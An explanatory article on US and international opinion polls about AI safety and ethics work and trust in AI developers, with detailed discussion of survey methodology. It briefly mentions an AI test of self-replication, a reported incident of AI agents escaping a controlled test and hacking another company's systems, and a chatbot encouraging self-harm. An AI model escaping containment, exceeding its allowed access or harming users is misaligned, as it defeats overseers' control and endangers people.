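# Public perception of AI safety and ethics work and its effect on trust in AI

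## What counts as safety work, ethics work and trust in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, draw, program and answer questions came into everyday use in the early 2020s. The few companies that build the most capable general systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. These companies, universities and some governments employ people to make such systems safe and fair. Most of the public never encounters this work directly. Pollsters and social scientists study what people believe about it and how those beliefs affect their trust in AI, mainly through opinion surveys and less often through experiments.

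McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% of US adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Such concern can be about many things, such as jobs, privacy or schools. Perceived neglect is the narrower belief that AI developers do too little safety or ethics work for the systems they build. Someone can be very concerned about AI without holding this belief, for instance if they think the companies are doing all they can with a dangerous technology. People who do hold it often point to capability progress, meaning improvement in what AI systems can do, as measured by tests or noticed by users.

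### Safety work and ethics work

Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group called the Alignment Research Center tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found that they were not effective at it. OpenAI described the test in GPT-4's system card, a document developers publish with a model to report its safety tests and known risks.

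Ethics work is research and practice on fairness, privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI systems already in use. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs already on sale that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them was wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women.

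AI safety and AI ethics research developed separately. Safety research began largely with philosophers and independent writers who, from the 2000s on, worried about machines more capable than people. It entered company laboratories and university departments in the mid-2010s. Ethics research drew on computer science, law and the social sciences, and first studied programs that already helped to decide who got a loan, a job or bail. The two communities still have largely separate conferences and funders, and they have quarrelled in public over open letters calling for a pause in AI development. Their concerns overlap, however, in cases such as a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm.

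Outsiders have little reason to learn this distinction, and pollsters seldom ask them to draw it. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), respondents rate their confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". A person who answers "none" may be thinking of a biased hiring tool or a system that escapes human control, and the results don't show which. Other pollsters put both sorts of harm in one list. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a poll by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* had people rate the risks of greater economic inequality and human extinction. Of the respondents, 54% saw a high risk of greater inequality and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, so people do tell harms apart when asked about each one. The poll doesn't show whether they know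 that different researchers work on these harms. That depends on the visibility of safety and ethics work, meaning how far people outside the field know that it exists, who does it and what it found.

### What trust rests on

Trust is willingness to rely on a system, a developer or a regulator without being able to check it yourself. This definition follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work. It defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, expecting them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust is therefore different from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. If a boss always punishes people who bring her bad news, her employees can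 predict what she will do, but they won't trust her with bad news.

Using AI is also different from trusting it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. People can use a tool they distrust if they check its output, or if a wrong answer would matter little.

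Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceptions of the other party:

- Ability is skill in some particular domain. A good engineer may be hopeless with customers, so trust in one domain does not carry over to another.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. A firm that consistently puts profit first has principles of a kind, but few of its customers would count them as integrity.

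They add a person's general propensity to trust others, which matters most when that person has little information to go on.

Apparent neglect of safety could damage trust by lowering perceived ability, goodwill or integrity. People may think that developers do not know how to make their systems safe, do not care to, or promise safety and then break the promise. These doubts need different remedies. A technical report full of test results might reassure someone who doubts a company's ability, but would probably do little for someone who thinks the company puts revenue first. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties but have seen little of the other side's goodwill. Most of the public is in roughly that position with AI companies, though this stretches a model built for two parties inside an organisation.

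The model also applies only where the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own. It therefore suits a company or a regulator better than software, which is one reason to distinguish between trust in an AI system, trust in its developer and trust in those who oversee the developer. Quinnipiac's question about AI-generated information concerns the system. Pew asks about companies and, separately, about the government's ability to regulate AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Those businesses include banks and supermarkets that use chatbots, so the answers are weak evidence about trust in frontier developers. People who distrust one party do not necessarily trust another. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from the US and the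 UK and concluded that people there support regulation but trust neither companies nor governments to carry it out well on their own.

Trustworthiness is whether the trusted party deserves that reliance, whatever people believe. Mayer and colleagues instead use the word for the trusting person's perception, so a study in their tradition that measures "trustworthiness" is usually measuring opinion. Trust may not match trustworthiness, because people may never have heard of a careful developer's safety team or may be persuaded by a careless developer's advertising. Higher trust is therefore good only when the developer deserves it.

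Trust is hard to measure even when a pollster fixes the facts in advance. Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose it had been proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human does. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on the human alone, and 81% on both. A computer scientist at the university interpreted this as a lack of trust. But two readers may catch what one misses, so even a person with complete faith in the tool could sensibly want both. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that trust is a construct, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers about reliability, integrity or competence.

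### A causal chain and the evidence it needs

A common account of public opinion on AI runs as follows:

1. People notice that AI systems are progressing fast.
2. They conclude that safety work lags behind.
3. They trust developers less.
4. They support slowing AI development down.

Supporters of this last step may want a pause, which stops some class of AI development for a time, or a slowdown, which lets it continue more slowly.

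Each link is a causal claim that needs its own evidence. To show that people notice progress, researchers would have to ask the same question over several years and compare the answers with measured capabilities. Quinnipiac asks a similar question, whether AI is moving faster than people expected, but this measures surprise. A person who expected rapid progress and saw it would say the pace is about as expected.

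Testing whether noticing AI progress leads people to think safety work is neglected requires an experiment. In a vignette experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different short descriptions and compare their answers. One group might read about an AI system that has improved enormously in a year and another about one that has barely changed, and both would then judge whether safety work is keeping up. Because the groups are random, a difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the descriptions. The weakness is that reading a paragraph is a poor substitute for living through several years of AI news.

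To test whether neglect leads to distrust, researchers can vary the safety work described in a vignette or measure trust before and after a real change. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, did the latter inside an organisation. In their nine-month quasi-experiment, introducing an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised their trust in top management. Employees' perceptions of management's ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the effect. A quasi-experiment lacks full random assignment, so it gives weaker causal evidence than a true experiment, but it lets researchers follow trust as a practice changes.

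The last link is probably the hardest to test, because researchers can't assign people to distrust a company. They can give some people information that lowers trust and see whether support for a slowdown rises. They then have to rule out that the information raised support in some other way, perhaps by making AI itself seem more dangerous.

Most surveys report a correlation between two answers that the same people gave in one interview. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), for example, people who think AI will take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects. Fear for jobs may cause the wider pessimism, a general dislike of AI may produce both answers, or both may come from the same news programmes. A finding that people who perceive neglect also want a slowdown would be ambiguous in the same way.

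Within one survey, heavier use of AI can go with more favourable views in one comparison and less favourable views in another. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the US to be negative, against 29% of heavy users. But adults under 30 were both more likely than those over 65 to be heavy users (37% against 21%) and more pessimistic (47% against 30%). The first difference therefore doesn't show that using AI makes people more favourable towards it.

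Interviewing the same people more than once can show which of two beliefs changed first, but it cannot rule out an outside event that changed both. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. Among them, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share expecting AI to affect the country negatively did not detectably change.

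### Samples, margins of error and wording

How a survey recruits people often matters more than how many it recruits. Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a defined population, which lets them calculate the sampling error. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, while Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos survey standing panels that they or their suppliers recruited at random, mostly by post. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for a panel, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

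Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed. This is an extreme case, because when hardly anyone holds a belief, a few careless or joking respondents can outnumber those who do. Such respondents distort the results much less when opinion is evenly split.

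The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Annenberg's summer survey had 1,320 respondents, so a share of 50% would have a margin of about 2.7 points. Weighting counts some people more than others, which adds noise. Annenberg puts this "design effect" at 1.67, and multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.5 points, which matches its published margin. Subgroups have larger margins, about 8 points for the survey's 253 non-users. Sampling noise also affects comparisons over time. McClain and Park's 52% was up from 50% a year earlier, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

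CBS News also reports a margin of error of 2.5 points for its survey. But its pollster, YouGov, relies on volunteers, so that margin is accurate only if the weighting has removed the differences between them and everyone else.

A poll's margin of error does not include the effect of the question itself. In the Ipsos poll, 42% of respondents called AI good for society and 50% called it good for them personally, though the same people answered both questions in the same interview. The order of the answer options also affects responses, so Pew Research Center (2026) swaps "more excited" and "more concerned" at random and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last.

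That middle answer has a large effect. Roser, writing for the research publication Our World in Data in November 2026, compared five US surveys, all with probability samples:

| Survey (2026) | What people judged | Positive | Middle answer | Negative | Negative per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% | 5.8 |
| Gallup | Harm or good to society | 9% | 52% | 39% | 4.3 |
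| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Effect on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 34% | not offered | 55% | 1.6 |
| Ipsos | Good or bad for society | 42% | not offered | 57% | 1.4 |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%. Roser's main point, that negative answers outnumber positive ones, holds in every row. The size of the lead is much less certain. He stresses Pew's ratio of more than five to one, but the ratio was only about three to two where people had no middle answer to choose. The positive share is 25 points higher in Quinnipiac than in Gallup, while the negative share is only 16 points higher. If the surveys were otherwise alike, this would mean that many people who choose the middle answer lean positive when they have to pick a side.

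The polls also differ in other ways. The pollsters asked about different things in different months, and Quinnipiac polled by telephone. Annenberg offered a middle answer and still found twice as many positive respondents as Pew or Gallup. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a single pollster would have to offer it to a random half of one sample but not to the other half.

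## Does the public think AI companies neglect safety and ethics?

In a September 2026 poll of 1,277 US adults by the news agency Reuters and the pollster Ipsos, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times. In a random sample of that size, chance could move the figure by about 2.4 points either way, which still leaves a clear majority. Polls about whether AI is good or bad for society reveal little about perceived neglect, because respondents aren't asked whether developers are doing enough.

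Reuters paraphrased the question instead of quoting it, and the exact wording matters because people can worry that companies neglect safety and ethics while thinking they probably don't. If Ipsos asked people how worried they were, the 73% may include many who were only a little worried. If it asked them to agree or disagree with a statement, some will have agreed out of haste or politeness, which is common in surveys. So 73% is roughly the share of Americans who have doubts about the companies' efforts, and the share convinced of neglect is probably smaller.

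People were less sure about AI's overall effect. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or did not answer. The negative share was up from 36% in August and was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, but two samples of this size can easily differ by three points by chance. Most respondents (55%) said slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing, and 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown and stronger oversight.

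The same people answered every question, and 73% worried about neglect while only 39% thought AI's impact was negative. At least 34% of respondents therefore worried about neglect without calling the impact negative. By the same subtraction, at least 18% worried about neglect without saying that a slowdown would be good.

Reuters described the September sample only as online and nationwide. Ipsos may well have drawn it from its KnowledgePanel, which Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes as probability-based. Ipsos (2026) used that panel for a similar poll in June, with a sample of almost the same size (1,262).

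The poll's timing may have raised the result. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and earlier in September an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Reuters gave no earlier result for the question about preventing harm, so the poll doesn't show whether the worry was new.

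### Three kinds of question

Pollsters who ask about AI companies and safety may be measuring any of three opinions:

- Perceived neglect is a judgement about what developers do. The question about whether companies have gone far enough belongs here, despite its soft wording.
- Distrust is unwillingness to rely on them. Someone may distrust a company because of its record on privacy, or because they dislike its owner, and have no idea how much safety testing it does.
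- A preference for caution is a view of what developers should do. People who think the companies are already careful can hold it too, just as passengers on a very safe airline would still put safety ahead of punctuality.

The three often go together, but an answer to one kind of question can't stand in for an answer to another.

### Does the government take the risks seriously?

Many US voters also think the government is neglecting AI risks. Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, from 30 September to 5 October 2026. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that 57% of the registered voters said President Donald Trump's administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

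These figures are lower than September's 73%, but they don't show that Americans judge the government less harshly than the companies. The October question apparently asked people to make a judgment, which is a higher bar than saying they are worried, and Reuters reported results for registered voters rather than all adults.

Partisanship probably explains part of the criticism of the administration. In the June Ipsos poll, 64% of adults disapproved of how Trump was doing his job, and people who dislike a president tend to fault him on most subjects. Still, a third of Republicans in the October poll also criticized the administration. Voters are not neatly divided by party on AI itself. When Ipsos asked in June which party had the better approach to AI, 52% of adults did not know, compared with at most 32% on each of the other twelve issues listed, from healthcare to corruption.

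The October question also did not specify which risks it meant. In the same poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62% thought it could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. A voter who thinks Washington is ignoring job losses could say it isn't taking AI's risks seriously without having safety testing in mind.

Expectations of the government were no better earlier in the year. In May, CBS News found that about two-thirds of Americans doubted the US government would make sure AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents shared that doubt, while Republicans were divided.

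### Is ethics a separate complaint?

Few pollsters ask about ethics by name, but researchers at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics did so in a November 2023 survey of 3,000 American adults. They found that 55% believed AI companies were not considering ethics when developing AI. TechTarget's *AI companies losing public trust in safety* reported the poll in 2024.

Taken literally, that is a harsher criticism than the one in the September 2026 poll, because a company that has "not gone far enough" may still have done a good deal, while one that is not considering ethics has done nothing. But "ethics" may mean work such as testing a hiring program for bias to a researcher and simply decency to someone answering a poll, in which case anyone who thinks the companies are greedy would agree. Because of this ambiguity and the three years of events between the polls, the 55%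 and the 73% can't be used to tell whether Americans think companies neglect ethics less than safety.

One question in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) avoids much of this vagueness by asking about a specific practice, whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". Transparency is a standard concern of ethics work, and respondents can answer yes or no. But the question covers every business that uses AI, so the answers may reflect views of employers that hide their use of hiring programs rather than views of frontier developers.

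Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey that asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over which harms from AI worried them. YouGov ran it online in November and December 2025. Of the respondents, 64% worried about job loss, and 56% worried that people would come to depend on AI and lose the ability to think for themselves. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". When asked where government should be heavily involved, majorities chose only privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

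Many of these are ethics topics, or kinds of misuse that both fields study. If people had the same harms in mind in September 2026, many of the 73% were thinking of privacy, children and crime, and not only of machines that escape control. But the Anthropic survey came before the widely reported incidents of 2026, and it did not measure whether people thought companies were doing enough about each harm.

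### How far people trust the developers

In November 2026, Pew Research Center found that 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders, a lower share than for the other groups it asked about. Pew's notice of the result doesn't include the question's wording or describe the sample. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 10,247 panel members from 9 to 15 November, which may be the source. Of the panel members Pew invited, 89% took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. If people who distrust institutions are less willing to join a panel, even a random sample could overstate confidence in tech leaders.

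"Tech leaders" is also a broad group, and voters view some tech companies much more favourably than others. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May 2026 co/efficient poll that asked 1,566 registered voters about eight companies. Favourable views of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft exceeded unfavourable ones by an average of 20 points. For Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI, unfavourable views led by 20 to 42 points. A person with confidence in the head of Apple may have none in the head of OpenAI, so Pew's 33% is an uncertain guide to trust in frontier developers.

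YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question put to Americans on 13 November, covers only the leaders of major AI companies. But the words "in general" keep the question broad, since people may be judging a leader's honesty, wealth or politics. Leaders' personal reputations also differ greatly. In the co/efficient poll, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella had a net rating of −3, compared with −33 for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, −51 for Sam Altman of OpenAI and −66 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Zuckerberg's rating probably reflects two decades of social media as much as Meta's work on AI.

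Asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with only 10%. Yet 54% chose Google as the company they trusted for online search. Because Veleonis combines "none" with "unsure", the 59% includes both people who distrust all eight companies and people who know too little to choose. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises leaders on technology and public opinion, so it has a commercial interest in presenting low trust as a problem for the industry.

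The lowest figure comes from a frontier developer. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. No other institution on the list did worse, though governments did only slightly better:

| Trusted to make decisions about AI | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
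| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

This is less than half of Pew's 33%, but Anthropic asked about authority to decide, which is much more to grant than general confidence. Someone could think that Anthropic tests its models well and still not want it to set the rules, just as many people trust the medicines that drug companies make but would object if those companies decided which ones could go on sale.

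Anthropic has an interest in how people read its survey, because it sells AI systems and used the announcement to promote its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety testing for the most capable models. The finding that 71% of Americans want government involved in developing and regulating AI helps the case for those proposals, so it deserves more caution than the finding that few people trust AI companies, which reflects badly on the whole industry. Anthropic's national margin of error, only 0.6 points, has the same weakness as the one CBS News reported, because YouGov again surveyed volunteers.

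These trust questions don't show why people distrust the companies. CBS News (2026) came closer in May, when it asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Among Americans, 78% thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought they wanted scientific and medical advances, and 68% that they wanted to make tasks easier. Majorities therefore saw both selfish and useful aims. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the distrust suggested by the selfish aims is mainly doubt about benevolence. These answers don't imply that people think the companies skimp on testing, since a company that wants power also has reason to avoid accidents.

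### Trust outside the United States

All the polls above are American. Some international evidence comes from the Trust Barometer, a yearly survey by the public relations firm Edelman. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide between the 2025 and 2026 editions. China was among the few countries where it rose. Trust was around 30 points lower in the US than in China, and the gap was wider for AI companies.

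Jones attributes the Chinese result to tight control of information and limits on the press. That is plausible, since people who rarely read about accidents and resignations have less reason to distrust a company. But Edelman's totals are also consistent with other explanations. Chinese respondents may be judging Chinese companies, whose products and conduct differ from those of OpenAI or Meta, or they may be less willing to criticise large companies to a stranger.

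They also measure trust rather than perceived neglect. A Chinese respondent might trust a developer because she thinks it works hard on safety, or because she expects the state to punish it if it doesn't. The review by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues covered the UK as well as the US, but its findings on trust and regulation don't show that people in the UK, let alone the EU or India, would answer the September 2026 question as Americans did.

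### Wanting caution

Large majorities of Americans choose caution when pollsters ask them to weigh it against staying ahead of other countries on AI. In the September 2026 poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 73% thought it was more important for the US to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported a similar split among registered voters in December 2025. About 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to managing the risks of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

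These questions produce clear results partly because they give respondents little room to express doubt. In the September poll, 96% chose one of the two answers, but half of the same respondents gave no verdict on AI's impact on society and about a third gave none on a slowdown. Some people with no firm opinion will have picked the pro-safety answer because it sounded more sensible and few people want to oppose safety.

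Both questions also give national rivalry as the reason for speed, and other reasons might be more attractive. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. A poll that asked people to choose between caution and earlier cures might well find a closer result.

When people have to choose among several kinds of caution, more of them choose legal liability or putting safety ahead of growth than a slowdown. Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest and let people choose up to three actions. Holding companies legally liable for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth with 44%. Independent watchdogs with real power drew 29%, and slowing development for the sake of safety drew 27%. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, about twice as many people (55%) said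 a slowdown would be good. Opinion may have hardened in the ten months between the surveys, but the format alone could produce such a gap, because a person can think a slowdown is a good idea and still prefer three other actions.

Support for regulation also reflects a preference for caution. In the October 2026 poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) had already found in August 2025 that 68% of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety.

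### How headlines mix the questions up

News outlets often report one kind of answer as another, as some did with the widely covered September poll. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, wrote for Reuters that people "worry" about "serious harm to society", but in the headline they "say" that the firms are not doing enough to prevent "disaster". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* went further. Its article reported that 73% of Americans "believe" companies had not done enough, but according to its headline, they said that companies "aren't preventing harm" at all.

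Other outlets presented a single reading as a trend. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) paired growing worry with the result on neglect in its headline. The only increase Reuters reported from August to September was a three-point rise in the share who thought AI's impact was negative. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) drew on the same small rise, in a series only six months old. People can also think AI's impact on society is negative without feeling anxious about it.

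The Straits Times' copy of the report included a summary, labelled "AI generated", which stated that 55% of Americans supported slowing AI development "for better oversight and safety". The article itself gives no reason for their support. The paragraph before the poll result mentions oversight and safety standards, but as things that AI companies were calling for. The summary thus presented an opinion about the pace of AI development as an opinion about safety.

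Some headlines about polls substitute one subject for another. TechTarget's headline said that companies were losing public trust "in safety", but the poll's main result on the companies was about ethics, and a single poll can't show that trust is falling. Fox News described support for "careful" development as voters wanting to "go slow", but people can want careful development without wanting it to be slow.

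Three separate poll results of 73% have added to the confusion. Two came in September, on neglect and on putting safety first. The third came in June, when Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, as CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI* reported. That was up slightly from 68% in 2023. Pollsters asked about the spread of AI in June and the conduct of AI companies in September, but a reader who saw the same figure in both months could easily conclude that one opinion had held steady all summer.

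## Does fast progress in AI make safety look neglected?

A common explanation for public worry about AI is that people notice how quickly it has improved since 2022 and conclude that safety work has fallen behind. This is plausible because anyone with a phone can see that chatbots have got better, while few people ever see a safety test. If the explanation is right, more people should think safety is neglected as AI becomes more capable, and reading about new capabilities should make people more doubtful about safety. Evidence against it would be that opinion held steady or improved through years of fast progress, or that news about AI made people more cautious only when it described harm.

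Pollsters have only recently begun asking directly whether AI safety is neglected, so their results can't yet show a trend. The best evidence comes from opinions they have tracked for longer, such as concern about AI and confidence in the companies that build it.

### Capabilities and opinion since 2021

AI has progressed quickly by two measures. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about as long as METR's tasks can reliably measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found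 that the best score on this index had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

Public concern followed a different path. McClain and Park give the share of each age group that felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
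| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The jump among all adults came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, according to the survey dates listed by Pew Research Center (2026). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey and released GPT-4 before the August one, so the jump fits the hypothesis. The next three years don't fit it, because concern stayed between 50% and 52% while METR's measure grew more than 250-fold after GPT-4.

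The hypothesis could still hold if people reacted once, when they discovered how fast AI was moving, and later progress only confirmed what they already thought. Some early results support this. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI development down in July 2023, and that 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favours a cautious approach to AI, but even a generous allowance for that leaves a majority. However, opinion would also stay flat if progress had no effect on it, so a flat trend cannot show which explanation is right.

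Fast progress in AI also does not easily explain the differences between age groups. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, even though both groups lived through the same progress.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because opinion became less negative during two years of rapid progress. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years, to 31%, then fell to 27%.

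In contrast to the Pew and Gallup results, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The difference may be due to the questions, since Fox asked only about worry, while Pew and Gallup asked people to weigh good against bad. Someone who found AI both more useful and more worrying than before would raise Fox's figure but might not change the other two.

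A daily survey shows more exactly when opinion turned. For *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones (2024) has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". He had 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, which is still slightly in favour. Jones estimates that support rose by 0.41 points a year until about 18 April 2025, then fell by 0.98 points a year.

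Jones calls this analysis speculative, and his respondents are volunteers who skew young. But if opinion really did improve for one year and worsen the next, AI progress alone can't explain the change, because Epoch AI's index rose at a fairly steady rate over both years.

Of the longer survey series, Pew's question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly comes closest to measuring perceived neglect. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in February 2026, the same share as in 2024. Over those two years, the share who used chatbots rose from about a third to about half, though Pew changed the wording of that question. Overall confidence in the companies did not fall, even though many more people had seen what the systems could do.

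### What "too fast" means

Majorities think AI is advancing too fast. The share was 63% in Pew's February 2026 survey, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and 65% about three weeks later. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found 64%, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. These figures show no increase over the year, though the pollsters offered respondents different answer choices. In Pew's survey, 16% said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three speeds.

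People who say AI is moving "too fast" may be thinking of many things besides safety work. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could think AI is moving too fast even if every self-driving truck had passed its safety tests.

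People can also think AI is advancing too quickly without being impressed by it. In YouGov's second survey, 43% rated AI's thinking and reasoning as worse than a human's, and only 17% rated it as better. Gallup found that views of AI's ability changed modestly between 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by 7 points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by 5.

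YouGov's results by age are weak evidence against the idea that noticing AI's abilities makes people think it is moving too fast. Adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think AI reasoned as well as humans or better (48% compared with 31%), but they were also more likely to think it was advancing at about the right pace (28% compared with 18%). The evidence is weak because it compares groups rather than individuals, and the two age groups differ in many other ways.

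Opinion can also recover while AI keeps improving. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reported that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026. By the first days of October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably. Sampling noise may account for a good deal of this change, but AI systems did not become less capable during that month.

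### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured the change between its spring and summer surveys of 2026 in two ways. One compares the full samples of 1,330 and 1,320 people, and the other follows only the 1,241 who took part both times:

| Opinion | Spring | Summer | Change between full samples (95% interval) | Change among the same people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
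| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |

The intervals in the last column are narrower because people tend to give similar answers both times. If *a* is the spring estimate and *b* the summer estimate, the variance of the change is Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2Cov(*a*, *b*). The comparison of full samples leaves out the last term, as if different people had answered each time. Someone who opposed data centres in spring usually still opposed them in summer, so the covariance is positive and subtracting that term reduces the variance.

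Opposition to data centres clearly rose. Among the people interviewed twice, the low end of the interval for the increase (9.0 points) is above the high end of the interval for regulation (7.1 points). Whether demand for regulation rose is less clear. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes it as having "held steady", which is a little too strong, because the data are compatible with both no change and a rise of up to 7 points.

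These results suggest that a visible local development can change opinion much more in four months than general progress in AI does. Residents can see data centres and may blame them for higher electricity bills. By the time Annenberg published its findings, people had protested in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. The survey doesn't show which of these changed people's minds.

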